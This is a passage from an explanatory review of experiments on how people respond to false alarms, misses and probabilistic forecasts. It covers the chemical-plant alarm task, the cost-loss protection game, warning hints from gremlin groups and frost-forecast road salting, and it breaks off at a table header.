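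Students who made mistakes mostly answered too many alarms. When 10 or 30 percent of alarms were true, 11 of 23 students answered too many, while 5 of 21 answered too few when 70 or 90 percent were true. Students who answered some alarms also tended to answer a larger share than were true. In the 30 percent group, they answered 47 percent on average. At that rate they would be right about half the time and earn 0.05 points per alarm, while ignoring every alarm would have earned 0.8.

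Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore an alarm completely and settled for a compromise. They also advise engineers to automate the response if more than half of the alarms are true and nobody can check them. The cutoff is one half because the penalties were equal, and it would be lower if misses were penalized more heavily. They recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm in power plants and aircraft, however often the alarms are false.

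Responding took only a few clicks in this game, so it took little attention. Responding to real alarms usually takes more work, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that people might comply less with them even when most are true.

### Checking before responding

People can often look before they act. The pilot glances at another instrument, or the cook opens the kitchen door. Checking has its own cost, which people pay before they know whether a response is needed, and it can save them from either error. If the check is perfect, its value is

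$$\min\{(1-\text{PPV})(V_{CR}-V_{FA}),\ \text{PPV}\,(V_{hit}-V_{miss})\}$$

The first term is what a check saves someone who would otherwise answer every alarm, and the second is what it saves someone who would otherwise ignore every alarm. The value of a check is the smaller term, because that term compares checking with the better of the two policies. In the chemical plant, both differences in value are 4 points, so a check is worth 2 points when half of all alarms are true, 1.2 points when 30 or 70 percent are, and 0.4 points when 10 or 90 percent are.

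In the second experiment, 80 students could open a menu and inspect an image of the container, which always revealed its true state. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't process orders. In the third, with 60 students, a check covered pressure as well as temperature and took about 14 seconds. The fourth, with another 60 students, went back to the shorter check but added a third task, replacing the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each completed replacement earned 7.5 points.

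| Share of alarms that were true | Value of a check | Most common response: short check | Most common response: long check | Most common response: short check, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | 1.2 points | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | 2 points | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | 1.2 points | Check | Check | Answer at once |
| 90% | 0.4 points | Answer at once | Answer at once | Answer at once |

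Being able to check alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. With the short check and no extra task, nobody in the groups with mostly false alarms ignored 90 percent of them. Students for whom nine alarms in ten were false made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms, compared with 87 percent for students whose alarms were nearly always true and who often answered without checking.

Manzey and colleagues call the constant checking of mostly false alarms "over-checking", because it took time from ordering. That seems too harsh, given the points at stake. In the three groups with the fewest true alarms, students sent about 60.5 orders per block when they could check and 74.7 when they couldn't, a difference worth 21 points. Before subtracting the lost orders, checking every alarm would gain about 16 points per block over ignoring them all if 10 percent were true, 58 if 30 percent were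 and 106 if half were. The comparison is rough, because it involves different students and an average over three groups, but it implies that checking lost a few points overall in the 10 percent group and gained many in the other two.

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is harder to explain with points. A check was worth the same when 10 percent of alarms were true as when 90 percent were, yet students checked far more in the first case. They were more willing to accept a 10 percent risk of a needless response than a 10 percent risk of a miss. Manzey and colleagues think that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse than the points did, or that people tolerate an error more readily if they made it by following an alarm.

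A difference in workload may have contributed. In the 90 percent group, where most alarms were true, bad containers were common and the alarm sounded about 72 times per 100 containers, compared with about 42 in the 10 percent group. Checking every alarm would have taken the 90 percent group much longer.

### Longer checks and heavier workloads

Lengthening the check from 8 to 14 seconds reduced checking slightly in all groups. The change was statistically significant, but smaller than one would expect if students were watching their points. The pattern stayed the same, and only 3 of the 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. Adding the coolant task had about four times as large an effect on checking, by the researchers' measure of effect size (0.133 against 0.034). The 10 percent group now left most alarms unanswered, and 3 of its 12 students ignored more than 90 percent.

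The extra task seems to have done more than increase the points students gave up by checking, because the longer check increased that loss by a similar amount, judging by time spent. The longer check took about 75 percent more time. The coolant task raised what students earned outside the alarm task from about 92 points per block to about 163, or 77 percent, so students gave up correspondingly more points for each second they spent checking.

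Students may have lost fewer orders to the longer check than its length suggests. Those who had it sent 59.0 orders in their only block, and those with the short check sent 58.8 in their first. Each order expired after 15 seconds and another replaced it, so a short check and a long one might often have made students miss only one order. Coolant exchanges, by contrast, each took at least 40 seconds and several steps, and an interruption could delay a reward worth five orders. Students probably noticed that delay more easily, though the experiments didn't test this explanation.

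Manzey and colleagues think the extra workload led students to trust the alarm system more, and say it made their choices somewhat more rational when alarms were nearly always true or nearly always false. This fits the fact that a check is worth least at those two extremes. But the busier students still checked more often when 30 percent of alarms were true than when 70 percent were, although a check was worth the same to both groups. The extra workload moved their behaviour towards the best policy but did not remove their special dislike of misses.

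Responding to an alarm in these experiments mostly took time and clicks. Walking to another exit or putting on protective equipment might affect people differently, and experiments on safety warnings have tested this.

People also spend attention checking for danger when an alarm is silent. With the short check and no extra task, students checked almost no green lights when 98 percent of them were correct, but about 40 percent when 93 percent were correct. Under the heavier workload, the same drop in accuracy raised checking only to about 9 percent. A system that misses a few dangers can therefore take up a disproportionate amount of a person's time. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, found that an alerting system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. They concluded that designers can be justified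 in accepting more false alarms.

### What people learn during a session

In a later experiment, reported in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students complete 100 ten-second trials. The students could earn up to 10 points per trial for keeping a drifting circle centred on the screen, and up to 5 for deciding whether photographs from a simulated drone showed a person. An automated aid helped them decide by announcing "danger" or "safe", but they had to leave the tracking screen to look at the photographs. The aid was right on 70 percent of its alerts and 84 percent of its "safe" messages, but nobody told the students this.

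At first the students reported a threat without looking on 29 percent of alerts, and by the last quarter of the session this had risen to 54 percent. In that quarter, 31 of the 41 students either nearly always followed the alert without looking or almost never did, and these two groups were almost equal in size. The average was therefore misleading again, because it seemed to show the group approaching the 70 percent that matching would predict.

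Both habits could have been reasonable. A correct report of a threat lost half a point for every second it took, and any wrong answer scored zero. Suppose a student can report without looking after one second, or look first and report after three. Reporting without looking earns 3.15 points per alert on average, and looking first earns 3.95. Looking first is worthwhile only if the extra two seconds away from the tracking task lose the student less than 0.8 points, and that loss could easily differ between a skilled tracker and a clumsy one.

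The students' detection scores barely changed over the session, from 102 points in the first quarter to 99 in the last, while their tracking scores rose from 156 to 202. Some of that improvement must be due to practice, but the students also spent more time on the tracking screen. Schuler and Yang didn't vary the points or the cost of looking, so the experiment can't show whether changing either would have changed the students' habits.

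## Paying to avoid a loss: the cost-loss game

In the alarm experiments, people who heeded a warning mostly lost time, and it was hard to say what that time was worth. A simpler method is to charge money for protection and vary the price. Bolton and Katok (2018) did this in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* with 240 students at an American university, who each played 100 rounds of a game based on the cost-loss model.

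In each round, a student had 150 tokens and might lose 100 of them. The student could pay for complete protection or accept the risk. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of the students and 75 for the other half. After each choice, the students saw whether the loss had occurred, even if they had paid to avoid it. A thousand tokens were worth a dollar, and the average student earned 17 dollars, including 5 for showing up.

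The probability of the loss changed every round, and the students knew it would average 50 percent. At each price, 30 students knew only that. Another 30 saw the exact probability for the round, 30 received a recommendation to pay or to run the risk, and 30 got both. The recommendations followed the cost-loss rule, so students received advice to pay when the probability was above 25 percent if their protection cost 25, and above 75 percent if it cost 75. According to the instructions, following the advice would earn the most money on average, but the advice could be wrong in any one round.

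With an average risk of 50 percent, the default is to pay at the low price and to run the risk at the high price. The table shows how often students took the best action for the round.

| Cost of protection | Best action in the round | No forecast | Probability | Recommendation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Pay (default) | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| 25 | Run the risk | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |
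| 75 | Run the risk (default) | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| 75 | Pay | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |

Students without a forecast couldn't tell one round from another, so their 28 and 22 percent measure only how often they departed from the default. They gave up 25 tokens on average each time they did.

### Leaving the default action

When protection cost more, students followed recommendations to pay less often and recommendations to run the risk more often. They followed 87 percent of recommendations to pay when protection cost 25 and 62 percent when it cost 75. For recommendations to run the risk, the figure rose from 68 percent at the lower price to 86 percent at the higher one. If students had only disliked spending tokens, they would have welcomed advice to keep them at either price.

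Bolton and Katok conclude that students' response to a forecast depended mainly on whether it pointed towards the default action or away from it, and much less on whether the action was paying or running the risk. (They call the default the "status quo action" and the alternative the "siren action".) Students followed 86 or 87 percent of recommendations to take the default, whichever action that was. They followed 62 percent of recommendations to leave it by paying and 68 percent of those to leave it by not paying. This six-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about nine points, so the experiment gives no good evidence of an extra reluctance to pay.

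This conclusion is limited because the average risk was 50 percent throughout, so raising the price from 25 to 75 also switched the default from paying to running the risk. Price and default never varied separately. Someone who thinks that 25 is a bargain and 75 is too much would resist the same advice as someone who dislikes leaving the default. The mirror result rules out a general dislike of paying, but it doesn't rule out a dislike of paying a lot.

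A different design could separate the two. With protection at 75 and an average risk of 90 percent, paying would be the default even though it was expensive. Experimenters could also keep the average risk at 50 percent and charge 10 or 40. Paying would be the default at both prices, so the higher price would explain any fall in compliance. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, used both low and high average risks, but to study how much people will pay for a warning.

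In its more familiar sense, a "default" is an option labelled or selected in advance. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that people favour an option more when it is presented as the status quo. Bolton and Katok's students saw no such label and had to make a new choice every round, so this kind of inertia can't explain their reluctance.

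People may also abandon a labelled default quickly. Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024), in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, marked one of two buttons as the recommended default in each of 100 trials. For some participants, this button protected against a rare loss. It earned one point less than the other button in nine trials out of ten and ten points more in the other one, which made it slightly better on average. Participants didn't know this in advance, but they saw the results of both buttons after each trial. They accepted the default 36 percent of the time, or 33 percent in a second study where the computer had already selected it. When the default earned more in every trial, participants accepted it almost 90 percent of the time.

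Roth and colleagues think that people judge a recommendation by a few past cases, which often don't include the rare loss. This explains why people give up protection that usually turns out to be unnecessary. It doesn't explain the results of the cost-loss game, because the advice students resisted there was usually right.

### Which mistakes lost the most money

Bolton and Katok's benchmark for risk-taking implies that the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. If so, advice to leave the default came in about a quarter of rounds and was right 87.5 percent of the time, while advice to take the default came in the rest and was right 62.5 percent of the time. A warning to pay 75 was therefore a much better sign of a coming loss than a warning to pay 25, yet students heeded it less.

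Students had less to gain from following advice when it meant leaving the default, though. When the advice was to pay 75, the average risk was 87.5 percent, so paying saved 12.5 tokens on average. When the advice was to pay 25, the average risk was 62.5 percent, and paying saved 37.5. Following advice to run the risk likewise saved an average of 12.5 tokens when it meant leaving the default and 37.5 when it didn't. Over the whole session, a student who always took the default would have earned only about 31 cents less than one who followed every recommendation. Students might have been more willing to leave the default for a larger sum.

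The small gains also change which mistakes matter. Counting both payments and losses, students who had only recommendations lost about 52 tokens per round when protection cost 75 and 26 when it cost 25. Students without forecasts lost more, about 56 and 33. But always taking the default would have lost only 50 and 25, and always following the advice 47 and 22. More than three quarters of the advised students' avoidable losses came from rejecting advice to take the default. They rejected it only about 13 percent of the time, but it came three times as often as advice against the default, and each rejection cost three times as much. When protection cost 75, they therefore lost more by paying against advice than by ignoring warnings to pay.

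Compliance varied widely between students. At the low price, students followed advice to run the risk 68% of the time on average, but the standard deviation was about 40 percentage points, so some must have followed nearly all of this advice and others very little of it. Among students who saw probabilities, the standard deviation was only about 8 points.

### Seeing the probability instead

Students who saw the probability paid in 88 percent of rounds when it was best to pay 75, and in 78 percent when it was best to pay 25. They were more likely than advised students to leave the default when they should, and less likely to stay with it when they should. All four differences were statistically significant. Bolton and Katok infer that probabilities are better at persuading people to leave the default, and recommendations at persuading them to stay with it.

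Partial adjustment could produce much of this pattern without any difference in persuasiveness. Suppose the price is 75, so the best threshold is a risk of 75 percent, but a student pays whenever the risk is above 60 percent. This student always pays when paying is best and makes mistakes only between 60 and 75 percent, where the best action is the default of not paying. Now suppose the price is 25, so the best threshold is 25 percent, but another student pays only when the risk is above 40 percent. This student never pays when not paying is best and makes mistakes only between 25 and 40 percent, where the best action is the default of paying. Both students would take the best action in every round that called for leaving the default and in 80 percent of the others. In the experiment, students took the best action in 88 percent of the rounds that called for leaving the default and 81 percent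 of the others at the high price, and in 94 and 78 percent at the low price.

The overall rate of payment fits this account. If the probabilities were evenly spread, students who could see them paid in about 60 percent of rounds when protection cost 25 and 36 percent when it cost 75, while the best policy was to pay in 75 and 25 percent. They paid too rarely when protection was cheap and too often when it was expensive, and their rate of payment changed with the price about half as much as it should have. The published averages don't show at which probabilities the students made mistakes, so this reading is only plausible. If the mistakes fell close to the best threshold, where either choice is nearly as good, these students lost about 23 tokens per round when protection cost 25 and 48 when it cost 75, and did better than the advised students.

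Risk aversion can't explain why students ignored 38 percent of the recommendations to pay 75. The recommendations assumed that students cared only about the average result, and a student who dislikes risk should be more willing to pay than that assumption implies.

Bolton and Katok reject risk aversion as the explanation by comparing the advised students with those who saw probabilities. If students are risk-averse, those who are advised should find the advice too bold and run the risk less often than those who see the probabilities, whatever the price of protection. In the rounds where running the risk was best, the advised students ran it less often when protection cost 25 (68 percent, against 94 percent of the time for those who saw probabilities) but more often when it cost 75 (86 percent against 81). The paper's text reverses these two directions, which fits its figures only for advice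 to pay for protection. The argument works either way, because the direction changes with the price.

The researchers see a small role for risk aversion. When protection cost 75, students who saw the probability started paying at somewhat lower probabilities than a risk-neutral person would. But when protection cost 25, students who saw the probability failed to pay in 22 percent of the rounds in which paying was best, whereas risk aversion would have made them pay more often. Both results can be explained by students starting to pay at a probability too close to the middle of the range.

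### After a forecast turns out wrong

Bolton and Katok suggest that recommendations are weak because they sound certain, so people lose faith in them when they turn out wrong. To test this, they counted how many forecasts had already turned out wrong for each student and estimated how that number affected the student's next choice. For students who saw only a probability, a forecast counted as wrong if the action it implied turned out to be the worse one.

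Past forecast errors made students less willing to leave the default when the forecast favoured leaving it, but had no reliable effect when the forecast favoured the default. Bolton and Katok suggest that students who stop believing a forecast do what they would have done without one, which is usually to take the default.

Each additional error lowered the odds of leaving the default on advice by about 9 percent among students who had only recommendations, and by about 5 percent among those who saw probabilities, with or without a recommendation. After five extra errors, a student who had only recommendations and would otherwise follow 62 percent of those to leave the default would follow about half. A student who saw probabilities and would otherwise leave the default in 88 percent of such rounds would do so in about 85 percent after the same number of extra errors.

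Even so, students followed advice to leave the default about as often late in the session as early on, because practice made them more willing to do so and errors made them less willing, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The estimate therefore relies largely on comparing lucky and unlucky students who had played the same number of rounds.

The effect was also larger when protection was expensive. In a fuller version of the analysis, each error lowered the odds for students who had only recommendations by about 6 percent when protection cost 25 and 10 percent when it cost 75. Bolton and Katok call the effect "a bit stronger" at the high price. This is the experiment's best sign that the two prices differed in more than their defaults, because both figures concern advice to leave the default. But that advice meant paying 75 in one case and not paying 25 in the other, so the price was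 not the only thing that changed.

Although the researchers call this a cry-wolf effect, their count included misses as well as false alarms. Li, Li and Liang, in *Cry-wolf syndrome in recommendation*, use the term just as broadly in a model of a manufacturer and a forecaster. The breadth matters because, with evenly spread probabilities, a student whose protection cost 75 would see about 28 misses, in which a loss struck after a forecast that favoured running the risk, and only about three false alarms. These students became less willing to pay when they should, although so many misses might be expected to make people keener on protection. They seem to have lost trust in the forecasts altogether.

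In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) tested false alarms and misses separately and found a different result. They gave 2,000 people in Britain forecasts for ten imaginary seasons. Before each season, participants stated the most they would pay for protection against an extreme season, which would wipe out their 500 points. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate probabilities, another received forecasts that produced many false alarms, and a third received forecasts that produced many misses. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast.

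| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Most they would pay after a warning | Most they would pay without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Many misses | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms made people offer slightly less after a warning, which is the ordinary cry-wolf effect. Misses made them offer more, even when there was a warning, which a general loss of trust does not easily explain. The reason may be that these forecasts were biased in one direction, so people could learn which way to correct them. Bolton and Katok's forecasts were unbiased and erred only by chance, so students had no bias to correct. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also found that the stated probability affected offers much more than the history of errors did.

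### Explaining the advice

Bolton and Katok ran a second study to test whether people would trust recommendations more if they knew where they came from. The participants were 118 students at a university in Texas, mostly foreign graduates, and protection always cost 75. Half of the students read an explanation that the advice compared the cost of protection with the average loss expected at that round's probability. Some students in each half also saw the probability.

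The explanation did not significantly change how often students took the best action, but adding the probability did. As before, students given the probability paid more often when paying was best and ran the risk less often when that was best. The explanation weakened the effect of past errors by about 40 percent and the probability by about 64 percent, but providing both was no better than providing the probability alone. Students who read the explanation knew how the experimenters had arrived at the advice, but they still couldn't tell whether a recommendation to pay 75 meant a risk of 76 percent or 99 percent.

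## Paying for protection when the warning's error rates are known

Bolton and Katok's students could learn how often the forecasts were wrong only by watching them succeed and fail. Ugarov and colleagues instead showed people a warning's error rates before they acted on it. They ran their experiment at the University of Arkansas with 105 people in 2021 and another 102 in 2025, and the March 2026 version of their paper combines the two groups. Participants started with $25 and lost $20 if the computer drew a black ball from a box, unless they had paid $5 for protection. The cost-loss ratio was therefore 0.25, so a risk-neutral person should have paid whenever the chance of a black ball exceeded 25 percent.

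The experiment had four tasks of six rounds each. In the first, participants saw how many balls in the box were black and decided whether to buy protection. In the second, they made the same decision with a hint about the ball's colour. In the third, they estimated how likely each hint was to be right, and in the fourth, they stated the most they would pay for a hint. The computer picked one of the 24 rounds at random to determine their earnings.

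The hints came from cartoon gremlins of three kinds. Honest gremlins always named the ball's true colour, "black-swamp" gremlins always said black, and "white-swamp" gremlins always said white. Participants could see which gremlins were in a group, but not which of them the computer had picked to give the hint. With four honest gremlins and one black-swamp gremlin, a white ball gets a black hint one time in five, a false alarm rate of 20 percent with no misses. Replacing the black-swamp gremlin with a white-swamp one gives a 20 percent miss rate and no false alarms. Ugarov and colleagues used 12 groups, with error rates from 0 to 50 percent, and boxes in which 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the balls were black.

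### Decisions with and without a hint

Without a hint, 15 percent of participants bought protection when the chance of a black ball was 10 percent, 30 percent did when it was 15 percent, and 65 percent did when it was 30 percent. The best policy was for nobody to buy it at 10 or 15 percent and for everybody to buy it at 30. (Another passage in the paper gives 13 percent of participants at the lowest of these risks and 70 percent at the highest. The 2025 version has the same sentence, so those figures probably describe the first group only.)

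This gradual rise mostly reflects differences between people. About 70 percent of participants consistently bought protection at every risk above the one where they first bought it. But they started buying at different risks, and 61 of them were already paying at 15 percent or less. The mistakes were cheap, since buying protection at a 15 percent risk wastes 2 dollars on average and going without it at 30 percent loses 1.

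Hints changed people's responses a lot, but not always to the correct ones. The table shows averages over all four boxes. The estimates come from the third task, and the last column gives the share of decisions in which a risk-neutral person would have paid.

| Hint | Errors the group could make | True chance of black | Average estimate | Bought protection | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
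| White | None | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| White | Misses | 12% | 17% | 24% | 6% |
| White | False alarms | 0% | 21% | 28% | 0% |
| White | Both | 11% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| Black | None | 100% | 86% | 83% | 100% |
| Black | Misses | 100% | 62% | 86% | 100% |
| Black | False alarms | 51% | 67% | 81% | 88% |
| Black | Both | 54% | 56% | 88% | 92% |

People bought too much protection after reassuring hints. The clearest case is a white hint from a group whose only dishonest members were black-swamp gremlins. Those gremlins never say white, so the hint must have come from an honest one and the ball was certainly white, yet 28 percent of participants paid. People also paid more often after a white hint from a group that could make both errors than at a similar risk without any hint. With the hint, 41 percent paid at an average risk of 11 percent, while 15 percent paid at a 10 percent risk without one.

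Mistaken estimates explain part of this, since people paid more often after the kinds of white hint they trusted less. But the averages make most participants look more confused than they were. When the correct answer was 0 or 100 percent, 78 percent of estimates were exactly right. About half of the wrong estimates were 100 percent when the answer was 0, which people might enter if they were rating the hint's reliability instead of the chance of a black ball.

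After a black hint, between 81 and 88 percent of participants bought protection, whether the hint made a black ball certain or only about as likely as not. When it was certain, 14 to 17 percent still didn't pay, giving up 20 dollars to save 5. No attitude to risk can justify that choice, because the loss was certain. Some participants may have applied a rule without thinking about the hint. One wrote, "If there were only honest gremlins then I never protected", which, taken literally, means accepting a certain loss whenever an honest gremlin said black. The 2025 version, based on the first group alone, put the share who protected when a black ball was certain at about 85 percent, so adding the second group hardly changed the result.

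The low price of protection also meant that people could underestimate the risk and still have reason to pay. After a black hint from a group whose only possible error was a miss, the average estimate was 62 percent when the true probability was 100 percent, but paying was worthwhile at any estimate above 25 percent. If protection had cost 15 dollars, the break-even probability would have been 75 percent, and more of these underestimates would have led people to accept an avoidable loss.

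### What a warning is worth

Without a hint, a risk-neutral person takes the default action, which costs the smaller of $C$ and $pL$ on average. Someone who follows the hints instead pays $C$ after every alarm, true or false, and loses $L$ after every miss. A warning is worth the difference between these average costs, or nothing if following it would be no cheaper:

$$b^* = \max\{0,\ \min(C, pL) - [p\,P_{hit} + (1-p)\,P_{FA}]\,C - p\,(1-P_{hit})\,L\}$$

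With protection at 5 dollars and a loss of 20, the formula gives these values, in dollars, for three of the groups.

| Chance of a black ball | No errors | One false alarm per three white balls | One miss per three black balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 3.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 3.50 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.67 | 0 |

The zeros mark warnings that give a risk-neutral person no reason to change from the default action. When the chance of a black ball is 10 percent, the default is not to pay. If a third of white balls produce a false alarm, a black hint raises the chance to exactly 25 percent, where paying is no better than not paying. When the chance is 50 percent, the default is to pay. If a third of black balls produce a miss, a white hint lowers the chance to the same 25 percent, so the person gains nothing by not paying.

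False alarms and misses therefore reduce a warning's value by amounts that depend on how common the danger is. As long as the warning is worth something, each increase of ten percentage points in the false alarm rate should lower its price by 45 cents when 10 percent of balls are black and by 25 cents when half are. The same increase in the miss rate should lower the price by 15 cents in the first case and 75 cents in the second. The two effects are equal only when the probability of danger equals the cost-loss ratio.

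### What people offered

Ugarov and colleagues asked participants for the most they would pay for the hint, between 0 and 5 dollars. The computer then drew a price at random. Participants whose limit was at least the drawn price paid that price and got the hint, and the others decided without it. Under this procedure, nobody gains by naming a limit above or below what the hint is worth to them.

The offers were close to the formula's values on average, but many were much too high or too low. Only 22 percent were within 50 cents of the formula's value. A quarter were at least a dollar too high, and another quarter were at least 83 cents too low. The average offer rose from $0.86 when 10 percent of balls were black to $2.10 when half were. People were apparently willing to pay more for a warning when the danger was more likely, although a warning loses value once the danger is so likely that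 they should protect themselves anyway.

Offers fell too little as errors became more expensive. Among risk-neutral participants with fairly accurate estimates, when black balls were rare (10 or 20 percent), offers were 58 cents too high for every dollar that false alarms could be expected to cost. For misses, the corresponding excess was only 2 cents. When black balls were more common (30 or 50 percent), offers were 37 cents too high for every dollar of expected miss costs. (The expected cost of false alarms here is $(1-p)P_{FA}C$, as in the formula for the warning's value. The paper's text defines it differently, apparently by a slip.)

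Ugarov and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in which people neglect false alarms when danger is rare and misses when it is common. Their evidence is much stronger for rare dangers. When danger was common, offers were also about 30 cents too high per dollar of false-alarm costs, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the 37 cents for misses.

Ambühl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, had already found that people's valuations respond too little to the quality of information. Their participants bought information for a guessing game, and they undervalued good information and paid extra for information that might give certainty. Ambühl and Li attribute both biases entirely to how people revised their beliefs, not to their attitudes to risk. Some people consistently revised their beliefs more than others, and this was unrelated to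 measures of mathematical aptitude. The experiments in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) had similar results, with people reading too much into weak evidence and overpaying for it. The participants in Arkansas also overvalued poor hints, but they paid no premium for certainty. In guessing games, both kinds of wrong guess usually cost the same, so these games are poorly suited to testing whether people weight false alarms and misses correctly.

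### Treating two errors as one

Ugarov and colleagues think that many participants didn't distinguish the two errors and just counted dishonest gremlins. In every box, offers fell by almost the same amount whether the rate of false alarms or the rate of misses rose. As danger becomes more common, offers should respond less to false alarms and more to misses, so a person who gives both the same fixed weight will give too little weight to false alarms when danger is rare and to misses when it is common. The purchases of protection after a perfectly reliable white hint also fit this account, because they suggest that people distrusted a group for containing liars who couldn't have given that hint.

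When asked at the end how they had decided, 70 of 206 participants mentioned the presence or proportion of dishonest gremlins. This is weaker support than it seems because the question was about buying protection after a hint, not about pricing the hints. More than a dozen participants also explained, correctly, that a black-swamp gremlin could never have said white or that a white-swamp gremlin could never have said black, so the nearly equal averages may combine people who ignored the difference with people who understood it.

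The researchers considered several other explanations, but the pattern remained after they accounted for attitudes to risk and inaccurate estimates. Giving too much weight to small probabilities could explain the results for rare dangers but not for common ones. Participants might have expected to misuse the hints and so offered less, but allowing for their actual mistakes in the second task made little difference. Some people seem to value information for its own sake, since in 295 of 1,242 cases participants offered money for hints that could not affect their decisions. That might raise offers overall, but it would not explain why false alarms and misses lowered them equally.

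In Botzer and colleagues' experiment, students who saw an alarm's hit and false alarm rates made similar errors, while those who saw its predictive values adjusted much more to how common faults were. People who see a group of gremlins can tell the warning's error rates but have to work out its predictive value themselves, so a different display might have changed their offers. Ugarov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing expected frequencies, such as how many of the next hundred alarms will be false. Studies of medical tests have found this format helpful.

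They also suggest that a person who chooses a warning system this way may later stop heeding it. For example, after a year of false alarms, an owner may ignore a smoke alarm even if it never misses a fire. The experiment couldn't test this, because participants never lived with a warning they had bought.

Protection cost 5 dollars and the loss was 20 in every round, so the expected costs of false alarms and misses changed only when their probabilities did. The results therefore show how people respond to the frequency of each error at one response cost, but not at others. Raising the price of protection to 15 dollars would show whether the response cost matters. If half of the balls are black, adding ten percentage points to the false alarm rate should then lower an offer by 75 cents instead of 25, and adding ten to the miss rate should lower it by 25 cents instead of 75. A person who only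 counts dishonest gremlins would give the two errors equal weight at both prices.

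## Salting roads on a frost forecast

A town that salts its roads pays for the salt whether or not there is frost. In 2006, Mark Roulston and colleagues turned the decision of whether to salt into a laboratory game, which Susan Joslyn's research group at the University of Washington adapted for a series of experiments. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation from this group, reported several of them.

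Each student ran a road maintenance company for four virtual months of 30 nights, with a budget of $36,000 a month. Every night the student saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and could spend $1,000 on salt. If the student didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. The break-even probability was 1,000/6,000, or 16.7 percent. The chance of frost was always a whole-number percentage, so the best policy was to salt whenever it was at least 17 percent.

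In one experiment, LeClerc analysed the choices of 284 students in four groups. One group saw only the temperature forecast. Each of the other three also saw one of the following: the chance of frost, how many of 100 similar nights would bring frost, or advice from a computer that recommended salting when the chance of frost was at least 17 percent. Half of the forecasts were fairly accurate, and the other half had errors twice as large.

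On those nights, students who started with the accurate forecasts salted 74 percent of the time when salt was worthwhile and 21 percent of the time when it wasn't. Close to the break-even point, most mistakes were failures to salt. In the table, each unsalted night costs $6,000 times the chance of frost, which removes the effect of luck.

| Shown with the temperature | Salted at 10–16% risk | Salted at 17–23% risk | Average cost per night |
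|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 49% | $1,064 |
| Advice | 22% | 49% | $1,051 |
| Chance of frost | 10% | 35% | $1,015 |
| Nights in 100 | 21% | 46% | $1,013 |
| Best policy | 0% | 100% | $924 |

Students who saw the chance of frost were the least likely to salt when that chance was just above the break-even point, yet they had lower costs than students who saw only a temperature. Mistakes near that point add little to the cost. Leaving the roads untreated costs $1,200 on average at a 20 percent risk, only $200 more than salting, but $2,700 at 45 percent. Every group did worse than a manager who ignored the forecasts and spent $1,000 on salt every night.

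When LeClerc asked students about their strategy, 20 of those who saw percentages gave a risk at which they started salting. These thresholds averaged 31 percent, almost twice the break-even point. Only 2 of the 226 students in the three groups without advice mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

### Why students gambled

The payment scheme may have encouraged gambling. Students received a dollar in cash for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000. A student who salted every night would have exactly $24,000 left and earn no cash, so there was no penalty for gambling and finishing with less.

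Gambling for a bonus can't be the whole explanation. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, ran the game online with the same cost and penalty but paid everyone a flat dollar. The 249 people in the analysis failed to salt on 61 percent of nights when the risk was 17 to 23 percent, and salted on 23 percent of nights when it was 10 to 16 percent. A flat payment removes the reason to gamble for a bonus, but it also gives people little reason to be careful.

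According to LeClerc, people failed to salt partly because they generally take risks when every option is a loss. Partial adjustment would produce the same mistakes at a break-even point of 17 percent. Raising the price of salt to $5,000, and so the break-even point to 83 percent, could separate the two explanations. People who adjust only partially would then salt too often, while people who take risks when facing losses would still salt too rarely. In a similarly expensive condition of the cost-loss game, students who saw probabilities paid too often, which favours partial adjustment.

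In another experiment, LeClerc told some students that the computer's advice came from dividing $1,000 by $6,000, and gave them the 17 percent threshold. On average, they did no better than students who got unexplained advice or no advice. Students who received both advice and a probability did better than students who saw only a temperature, but LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) reported in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* that they did no better than students who received only the probability.

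### Advice with more or fewer false alarms

Students may have had good reason to distrust the computer, because most of its recommendations to salt were false alarms even at its best setting. It recommended salt on 42 of the 60 nights with accurate forecasts, and frost came on only 17 of those 42.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested whether the number of false alarms affected compliance. They analysed the choices of 354 students over 60 nights. Salt still cost $1,000, but the penalty was now $5,000, so salting broke even at a 20 percent chance of frost. The computer recommended salt when the chance of frost reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the group. Half of the advised students also saw the chance of frost, and a control group received neither the advice nor the chance of frost.

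LeClerc and Joslyn measured compliance by comparing how often students' choices matched the advice with how often the control group's choices would have matched it. A score of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Computer recommends salt at | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, with probability | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, with probability |
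|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
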